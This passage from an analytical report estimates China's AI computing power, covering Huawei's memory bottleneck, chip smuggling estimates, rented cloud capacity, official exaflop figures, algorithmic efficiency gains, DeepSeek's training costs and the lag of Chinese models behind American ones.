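The same calculation can also estimate how much memory a given number of chips required. The 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count needed 5.2 million stacks, and the 600,000 910Bs, which take four each, needed another 2.4 million. That makes 7.6 million stacks if no package failed, or 9.5 million at a yield of 80%. To secretly make twice as many of these chips, Huawei would have needed to find twice as much memory.

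Estimates of Huawei's memory supply vary widely, mainly because the company does not depend only on Chinese factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure allows for stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The assumption about foreign memory can therefore change the estimate of Huawei's output by up to a factor of four.

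SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, also identified memory as the bottleneck and found that Huawei was drawing on stockpiled parts, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*. A stockpile can reasonably explain high output in one year, but Huawei can use each memory stack only once. An analyst who uses the stockpile to explain high output year after year has to keep raising the estimate of its size or show where new memory is coming from.

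### How Epoch estimates smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Epoch combined two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and one from evidence of chips on sale in China.

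The first estimate starts with twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that total. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. In the second, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

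Epoch reduces these numbers because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then allows for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators have detected 25% of the diverted chips, which means multiplying the known amount by four. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000.

The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 for that year and between 20 and 200 for 2025, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that some buyers arrange their own smuggling without these sellers. This gives a median of about 700,000.

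The detection rate is the weakest part of the first estimate. It plays the same role as the detection probability in a search for a hidden program. If investigators detect 80% of smuggling, the true total is 1.25 times what they have found, but if they detect 10%, it is ten times as much. Epoch drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud to estimate a rate of 25%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is sensible, but no one has measured the detection rate for chips.

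The combined range is also narrower than the evidence justifies. It starts at 290,000, although the two estimates behind it start at 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging two estimates narrows the range in this way when their errors are independent. These errors are only partly independent, because five of the twelve cases involve both diversion and resale, and much of the evidence for both estimates comes from the press.

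ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 provides little independent support because it builds on the same working paper that Epoch's model of the resale market follows, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. A single discovery can also change the estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

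Trade records are a better check because they don't depend on a journalist finding a seller. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, also found diverted chips in six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the total. This evidence makes a very low estimate of smuggling less plausible, but it sets no upper limit because smugglers have other routes.

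### How much smuggling changes the total

China also has chips that it bought legally or made itself. Epoch's smuggling report implies that these amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, since it describes nearly 300,000 as roughly a quarter of the compute from those two sources. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total of about 1.5 million at the low end of the smuggling range and 2.8 million at the high end. The uncertainty about how much computing power China has at home is therefore less than a factor of two.

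The base is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. That is just over 1 million of about 20 million H100-equivalents, excluding chips from smaller Chinese makers. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and domestic production add up to 1.36 million.

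| Base, from legal imports and domestic production | Total with 290,000 smuggled | Total with 660,000 smuggled | Total with 1.6 million smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.3 million | 1.7 million | 2.6 million |
| 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 2.8 million |
| 1.36 million | 1.7 million | 2.0 million | 3.0 million |

The choice of base changes the answer by a few hundred thousand chips, which is less than the uncertainty about smuggling. Errors in the world total can be larger. Epoch AI (2026) found in April that it had overcounted the world's AI compute by about a million H100-equivalents because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. The error was about as large as China's whole legal and domestic stock, but it affected China's share of the world total, not the count of Chinese chips.

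Epoch's 90% range leaves a 5% chance that smugglers brought in more than its upper figure of 1.6 million. But a much larger number would require a great many chips to be missing from the rest of the world. Epoch's high estimate already equals about 1.1 million physical chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* left only about a million unaccounted for worldwide. Some smuggled chips may be among those the paper traced, though, if their recorded owner was a front company.

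Using a newer method based on customs data, Epoch found in October 2026 that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips that China makes. Adding the median smuggling estimate to Epoch's ownership figures gives a similar share, about 8%.

### Chips rented abroad

These totals leave out chips rented abroad, the largest source of computing power in ChinaTalk's count. American export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in Malaysia, the United States or Europe and use them over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates that they have access to about a million H100-equivalents this way, many in Southeast Asia. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

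Other estimates go far higher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. It subtracts the compute that American AI laboratories rent, then estimates how much of the remainder Chinese companies could be using. Nine million would be nearly half of the world's AI compute, and other companies need chips too. The article says the true figure is probably around 670,000, if press reports are accurate. Quoting only the 9 million gives a worst-case estimate based on what the public doesn't know about cloud customers, not on any sign that Chinese companies rent that much.

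Cloud companies know who pays them and how much computing each customer uses, so Chinese secrecy is not the main obstacle to counting the computing power that Chinese firms rent. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The US government could get much of the answer by requiring providers to identify their customers and report what they rent.

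A Chinese developer can do a whole training run on rented chips in Malaysia. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and trained models on rented servers there. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries, but that delay would matter only if one run were split between China and Malaysia. The size of the rented cluster is therefore a better guide to what they can train than its distance from China.

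Renting chips limits what a government can do with them. The owner can see how heavily a customer uses them and can cut off access, perhaps on American orders. Rented capacity can help a Chinese company build a commercial model, but it would be poorly suited to a covert project or to work that had to continue during a war.

An analyst who adds rented chips to smuggled ones must also avoid counting the same chips twice. The 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites may be in China, where they would count as smuggled, or in another data centre in the region, where Chinese companies may be renting them. Epoch allows for the possibility that none reached China.

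### Does the demand for chips confirm the supply?

ChinaTalk also tried to estimate the total from the work that Chinese chips do. The second article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the same as the supply count. The two analysts did not compare results until they had finished. The method has four steps:

1. Running finished models for everyone who uses them, from chatbot users to surveillance agencies, keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock.
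2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes a further 128,000, which brings the number to about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips that China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The total depends mostly on the 20% share assumed in the last step. A share of 30% would give 1.9 million, and a share of 10% would give 5.6 million. The 20% comes from conversations with experts and from figures that others have proposed, and by the article's own account, the whole result is sensitive to it.

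The last step also seems to count idle time twice. It divides 558,000 chips by 20%, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for requests or for the next training run. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, it should apply only to the 237,000 that serve users and the average of about 34,000 that train models. Dividing these 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

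The two counts may not measure the same thing. About a million of the 2.8 million chips in the supply count are rented, and without them the count is about 1.8 million. The demand count divides by the share of purchased chips in use, so it should give the number that China owns. Both articles acknowledge uncertainty, and the one with the demand count says that the two counts could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Their agreement adds little confidence that the true number is near 2.8 million.

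Demand for chips is a better argument against very large claims about China's computing power. If China had 10 million H100-equivalents, the work counted in ChinaTalk's estimate would occupy fewer than 6% of them. Chinese AI companies would have little reason to complain of shortages, but Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that they did. Anyone defending the 10 million figure would have to explain who was keeping the other chips from these companies, and why.

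### Owning chips and using them

A country can own many chips and still have few available for its best models. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus Explained* reports that many Chinese companies rushed to build large models in 2023 and later stopped, leaving chips idle. Some supposed 10,000-chip clusters turned out to be "fake" or "pseudo" clusters. Such a surplus can exist alongside a shortage, because a company that needs thousands of fast, connected chips cannot substitute idle ones scattered among other owners.

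Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that China can make up for its weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that a single total is an incomplete measure of computing power. Huang is right that AI work divides well among many chips, but a shortage of memory limits how many Huawei can make. Chinese developers still use foreign hardware where they can. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek ran its models for users mostly on Western chips.

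Individual sites give some idea of how much computing power one developer could gather. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Larger Chinese sites may exist. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the known Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because public data cover only part of the country's computing. China's total stock is a high upper limit on what one laboratory could use, since reaching it would mean taking chips from video recommendation, surveillance and every other user in the country.

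### How exaflops create alarm

Chinese officials publish totals for the country's "intelligent computing", or AI computing, in exaflops (billions of billions of calculations per second). These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many bits each number in the calculations has. An H100 chip can perform about 67 trillion calculations a second with the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for precise simulations. It can perform about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers, which are good enough for much AI work, and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

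A change in measurement method can look like a sudden build-up. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's figure of 90 exaflops of AI computing at the end of 2024. The ministry's figure for the first quarter of 2025 was 748 exaflops, according to the Digital China Summit (2025). China cannot have added seven times its existing AI capacity in three months, so the ministry must have changed how it counted, most likely by switching to operations on lower-precision numbers.

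In April 2026 another mismatch produced a much more alarming headline. A vice-minister announced at a press conference on 21 April that China had 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint of a *South China Morning Post* report, compared this public figure with the Chinese machines on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It suggested that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than public reports indicated.

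The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed with 64-bit numbers. The *South China Morning Post* report acknowledged this and estimated that 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230 on that measure. This conversion cuts the ratio from 6,000 to between 380 and 730. The ratio still compares a national total for AI data centres with a few supercomputers whose owners chose to submit results, and Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their best machines.

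Two months later the ratio fell again, for reasons unrelated to the number of AI chips in China. In June 2026 a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place at 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, 2026). The machines in the original comparison had totalled about 0.3 exaflops. With LineShine included and the format corrected, the ratio is between about 50 and 90.

Reports also mix planned capacity with capacity that is already running. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) describes a government target nearly four times the capacity that officials reported for the end of September 2026. *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, from the state newspaper Global Times, says that a data centre in Ulanqab has entered operation and gives its planned capacity as 2 gigawatts. At 130 megawatts for every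 100,000 H100s, a finished site of that size could run about 1.5 million of them. A reader who counted the planned capacity as already running would more than double the base of 1.2 million.

The official totals are much less alarming when converted correctly. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the official figure for June 2025 as 16-bit. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that figure is also 16-bit, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is within the range of 1.5 to 2.8 million reached by adding up legal, domestic and smuggled chips. If it counted 8-bit calculations, it would equal only about 800,000 H100s, fewer than China's legal and domestic chips alone.

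The latest figure is harder to explain. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives a total of 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026. If that is measured in 16-bit terms, China added the equivalent of a million H100s in nine months, more than all the domestic chips in ChinaTalk's count. Chinese factories may have produced more than outsiders expected, companies may have switched on chips they already owned, or officials may have started counting more sites. Someone inclined to a worst-case estimate could attribute the whole increase to hidden production. The ministry could largely resolve the question by publishing which chips it counts and in what number format. Until it does, outsiders can test the claim of hidden production by looking for the memory that so many new chips would need.

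## How far can undisclosed algorithmic advances stretch an estimate?

A better training method can make a rival more capable without more chips. Based on published figures, an analyst who allows for unknown methods can put the worst case about ten times as high as the best estimate, and even a perfect count of the rival's chips would barely lower that worst case. But a tenfold advantage would be difficult to build up in secret, and an advantage of two or three times is much more plausible.

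Outsiders have little to observe when a laboratory improves its methods. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point expresses doubt that anything similar will reveal the first AI that surpasses humans. A laboratory with a better training method can run it on the chips it already has, so it imports nothing and its building looks the same in satellite photographs.

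### Effective compute

Researchers describe the combined effect of chips and methods as effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of calculations that a developer's chips carry out. Algorithmic efficiency is a multiplier relative to some reference method, so a developer with an efficiency of three can do with 100,000 chips what would take 300,000 with the reference method. The term "algorithmic" is loose, because much of the gain may come from better training data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

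A large enough assumed gain in algorithmic efficiency can make up for any shortage of chips. By a mid-range estimate, the chips inside China have the computing power of about 1.9 million H100s. A tenfold advantage in efficiency would make them equivalent to 19 million, nearly as many as Epoch counted worldwide.

By the same formula, a developer could reach a given level of performance with many chips and ordinary methods, or with few chips and excellent methods. A strong model therefore does not show which combination its developer used, and people who suspect chip smuggling or a secret algorithm can both treat the model as confirmation.

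### How fast do training methods improve?

Researchers have only a rough idea of how quickly even published methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate, based on more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well language models predict text. Over that period, the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

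Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. Epoch AI's researchers calculated a much wider interval from updated data, 1.5 to 64 times. The original analysis also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could seriously distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

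Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and many more kinds of test. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, so they looked at families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Let *k* be the capability a family gains when the natural logarithm of its compute rises by one. Let Δ*b* be the yearly rise in capability that compute does not explain. The yearly gain in efficiency is then:

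e^(Δ*b* / *k*)

With their central values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, this comes to about six times a year. But they had enough data for only three families, all Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Because *k* is in the exponent, small differences in it change the estimate a lot. The first two families imply a yearly gain of four or five times, and the third implies about twenty. The full range is 1 to 50.

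The highest of the three estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher asked how quickly the compute needed to repeat an earlier achievement falls. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, he found the first model to reach it and then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The compute needed fell 16-fold per year at the median level, and about 60-fold per year in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most.

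The results for single levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The highest came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth as much. The difference came from Grok 3's inefficiency, not from a tenfold improvement in training within a week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another large model, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16.

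These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later training, including the kind that teaches models to reason step by step, which by one estimate helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The 2025 benchmark study includes some of this later training but excludes models that learned from the outputs of other models. Scher kept those models because a developer who is catching up can use whatever already exists. Such a developer also knows the goal is achievable and may have read how someone else achieved it.

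A catch-up rate is therefore useful for estimating how soon a rival could match an existing model. It is a poor guide to how far ahead a rival could secretly be, since a leader has nobody to copy. The estimates of three and six times a year are more relevant to that question, but they may be less well supported than they look. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the rate at three or four times a year. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another is based on falling prices.

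Scher did at least make his estimate testable by predicting that, by the end of September 2026, some model would match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier with about a twentieth of the training compute. A critic who considered his method unreliable predicted about a thirteenth. Their predictions were much closer than their argument about the method suggested.

### What a perfect chip count would achieve

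Suppose an analyst estimates a rival's effective compute by multiplying its compute by its algorithmic efficiency. The analyst is 90% confident that the compute figure is within a factor of 2 of the true value, and 90% confident that the efficiency figure is within a factor of 10. Assume the two errors are independent and log-normal, so that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The ceiling is the top of the 90% range for effective compute, so there is a 5% chance that the true value is higher.

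Errors of this kind combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, after taking logarithms:

combined factor = e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 10)²) ≈ 11

The ceiling is therefore 11 times the best estimate. Multiplying the two upper ends would give 20 times, which is too high for the same reason that the sum of the upper ends of several chip estimates is too high. The table shows how much the ceiling falls if the analyst learns exactly how much compute the rival has.

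| Uncertainty about efficiency | Ceiling, compute uncertain by a factor of 2 | Ceiling, compute known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 11 × best estimate | 10 × best estimate |
| Factor of 3 | 3.7 × best estimate | 3 × best estimate |
| Factor of 2 | 2.7 × best estimate | 2 × best estimate |

In the first row, knowing the rival's chips exactly would lower the ceiling by only about a tenth, while knowing its methods exactly would lower it from 11 to 2. An informant among the rival's engineers would therefore help far more than another satellite. Counting chips cannot refute an estimate that rests on secret algorithms, but it can shift the whole range. An analyst who finds half as many chips as expected has to halve both the best estimate and the ceiling.

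An uncertainty of a factor of 10 in efficiency is close to what researchers admit about the whole field's progress in a single year. The Epoch AI article gives a rough guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. That is a factor of five either way, or about eight at 90% confidence. But most improvements reach both American and Chinese developers, so they cancel out in a comparison between the two. An analyst needs to know the gap between the two sides' methods, which could be much smaller.

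The best evidence on gaps in compute efficiency is mixed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute and test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Some developers got up to 61 times as much from their compute as small developers did. Even among models from the same developer, those near the top were about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. A tenfold gap between two models is therefore not unusual.

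Proprietary methods mainly helped developers make good small models and mattered less for the most capable ones. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the most capable models' performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier during the study period. It is therefore easier to defend a worst-case estimate that a rival(has) built a small model with unusually little compute than one that it built the world's most capable model with a tenth of the compute. The study may understate recent gains from reasoning training, which was still new when its data ended.

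### The DeepSeek surprise

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave US policymakers and investors a real case to argue about. It released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason, on 20 January 2025. On some tests R1 came close to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had first previewed in September 2024. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI developers would still need so many chips.

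Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's estimate that training V3 cost $5.6 million. Its technical report on V3 based this on 2.788 million hours of H800 chip use at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators took it for the cost of developing the model. The figure also excluded salaries and what the company spent on buying chips. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, excluding the cost of V3 itself.

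Outsiders could check whether the reported hours were plausible. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments from which a model learns. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which over the reported hours is about 330 trillion per second for each chip. An H800 can do about three times as many with 16-bit numbers, so the reported hours imply an ordinary speed for a large training run. Anyone can count the parameters, because V3 is an open-weight model (its developer published the trained parameters), but the number of tokens is known only from DeepSeek's report.

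Others claimed that DeepSeek had far more chips than it admitted. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not discuss them because of American export controls. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several Nvidia models. It believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many H20s on order. If the remaining 30,000 were all H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's speed, the total would be only about 24,500 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total.

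DeepSeek's low reported cost for training V3 could have been accurate whether the company had few chips or many. It reported training the model on 2,048 chips, which would take about 57 days. A company with 50,000 chips would have used about 4% of them for that run and could have used the rest for experiments and for serving customers.

Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek and who supports export controls, argued in January 2025 that V3 fit the existing trend. He expected training costs to fall about fourfold a year and considered V3 somewhat weaker than the best American models from several months earlier. On those assumptions, a model that cost about an eighth as much as those models was normal progress.

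The answer depends on which rate of algorithmic progress one assumes. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. It speculatively guesses ten times as many for OpenAI's o1, assuming that o1 was built on GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 was built, came out seven and a half months after GPT-4o. Over that time, progress of three times a year would have cut the compute needed by half, and progress of six times a year would have cut it to a third. The catch-up rates of 16 and 60 times a year imply reductions of about 6 and 13 times. A tenfold reduction is therefore fast by the first two rates but ordinary for a developer catching up, as DeepSeek was. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of copying skills from OpenAI's models.

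Secrecy also explained little of the surprise. In May 2024, DeepSeek had published a more memory-efficient design, along with its method of using only part of a model for each token. It had described the training technique behind R1's reasoning in February 2024. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, across all its models in their data, DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, compared with about 60 times for Microsoft. People who took V3 as evidence of a hidden Chinese breakthrough had mostly overlooked papers that anyone could read. The episode shows how outsiders can misjudge a rival that publishes its work, but it is little help in predicting how well they would judge one that does not.

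### Could a rival build a large lead in secret?

A tenfold advantage takes time to build unless it comes from a single discovery. The table shows how long a laboratory would have to stay ahead if methods improved steadily and none of its improvements reached anyone else.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a threefold lead | Time for a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 25 months |
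| 6 times | 7 months | 15 months |
| 16 times | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60 times | 3 months | 7 months |

The last two rows use the catch-up rates, so they probably understate how hard a secret lead is to build. At three to six times a year, a tenfold lead takes between one and two years of research with no leaks and no matching discoveries elsewhere, though a single breakthrough could shorten that.

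#### Experiments need chips

AI laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to Epoch AI. Even poorer ones, such as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two combined. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas, and many of the most important ideas, including the modern language model and reasoning training, came from well-equipped American companies.

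A shortage of chips can also give a developer a strong reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and it loses less from a failed experiment than a company training much larger models would. DeepSeek's designs are good examples of the inventions that can result. Epoch still doubts that laboratories with a tenth of their competitors' compute will find new methods faster.

The need for experiments is a serious obstacle for a small company, but less so for a government that can requisition chips. Beijing could assemble 100,000 H100-equivalents for secret research by taking about 5% of the 1.9 million inside China. But a claim that a rival made its discoveries through large secret experiments implies that it used many chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can check.

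#### Some gains appear only at large scale

Developers with limited compute can also fail to recognize that their own idea is good. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade. Most of the individual changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, but multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. An analyst who lists a rival's known improvements and multiplies their effects will therefore overestimate its efficiency.

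The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models now use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level, so its advantage grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues projected their results to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together accounted for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

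A laboratory that can run only small experiments might test an advance as important as the transformer, see a modest benefit and drop it. Even if it recognised the idea's value, it would gain less from it than a competitor with more compute. Both problems make it harder for a rival to make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion, and the projection to 2023 extends the results by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data, which may explain much of the recent progress and could help small developers too. The finding makes it less likely that a developer could secretly make a huge gain with little compute, but does not rule it out.

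#### Ideas spread

A training method is hard to keep secret because a person can simply remember it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 ways such knowledge could leak, from hacking to a glimpse of a screen or a casual conversation at a conference. They think developers can prevent many of these leaks with ordinary security. Keeping ideas from the most capable foreign intelligence services would probably require isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. These measures would also slow research.

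Undisclosed advances might also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb, and he was right. A Chinese laboratory that had published regularly and suddenly stopped would arouse similar suspicion. Chinese analysts would learn less from the silence of the leading American companies, because those companies already keep many of their methods secret.

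Competitors can also rediscover a method once they know it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, although OpenAI had not explained how to train such a model. Epoch AI points out that a follower who learned the method immediately would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. A secret lead of several months is therefore normal, and at the rates above it could amount to a factor of two or three.

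Recent work differs on how long a lead from undisclosed algorithmic advances lasts. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that the leading companies have few important algorithmic secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) generally expects cheaper models to catch up with the frontier, but accepts that the leaders could slow this considerably by keeping their innovations private. Neither work measures how quickly secret methods leak.

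The strongest argument against a lead that lasts for years is that ideas spread, at least among companies whose researchers publish papers and change jobs. This argument is weaker for a closed state program like the Soviet biological weapons effort. An AI program run that way could probably keep its discoveries secret, but it would also cut its researchers off from much of the field they were trying to get ahead of.

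#### Results and prices

A developer with a much better method will usually want to use it, and its products should then be unusually capable or cheap. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output when OpenAI was charging $60 for o1's. Everyone could see from that 27-fold difference that something had changed, but not how much of the change was algorithmic. Prices also depend on profit margins and the cost of running a finished model, and a government could subsidise them.

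Test scores might reveal a sudden acceleration. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of AI progress and found that their benchmark scale could usually detect it within two or three months. Their method also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if it caught every real breakthrough, an alarm would raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of a secret one from 10% to only about 23%.

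A rival can avoid both tests by releasing nothing that uses its new method, but it then gives up revenue and outside users who might help improve the model. The worst-case estimate also needs a stronger assumption, that the rival is hiding a model as well as an algorithm.

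## What do released models reveal about the ones kept inside?

Tests of released AI models show only the minimum a developer can do, since it may be using a better model internally. In 2026, released Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American models on sale. A Chinese developer that held back its best model for six months could therefore have secretly had one roughly as good as those American models. That delay alone would not explain a much larger hidden lead.

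### Why a test score is only a floor

A released model's test scores cannot count against the claim that its developer has a better one inside. Suppose American testers find that a new Chinese model is mediocre. Someone who believes China is ahead can reply that the laboratory kept its good model for itself. If the testers find that the model is excellent, the same person can reply that the unreleased one must be even better. Either reply may be true, since a developer is nearly always working on its next model. But the claim becomes testable only when someone says how much better the unreleased model is.

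In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes how many people in Washington still wondered whether China had a secret advantage that tests did not capture, even though evaluations over the past year kept finding that Chinese models were behind. The size of the lag also matters for policy. Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese government would overtake them.

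Even the floor can be slightly wrong. A score may be too low if testers don't find the best way to use the model. It can also be too high if the developer trained the model on similar questions or on a stronger foreign model's answers. Evaluators therefore trust unpublished tests more.

### How evaluators measure the lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

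CAISI treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. It gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit all the results. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is then:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The agency converts θ into a score on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given question were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a question where GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of success, DeepSeek V4 had about a 7% chance.

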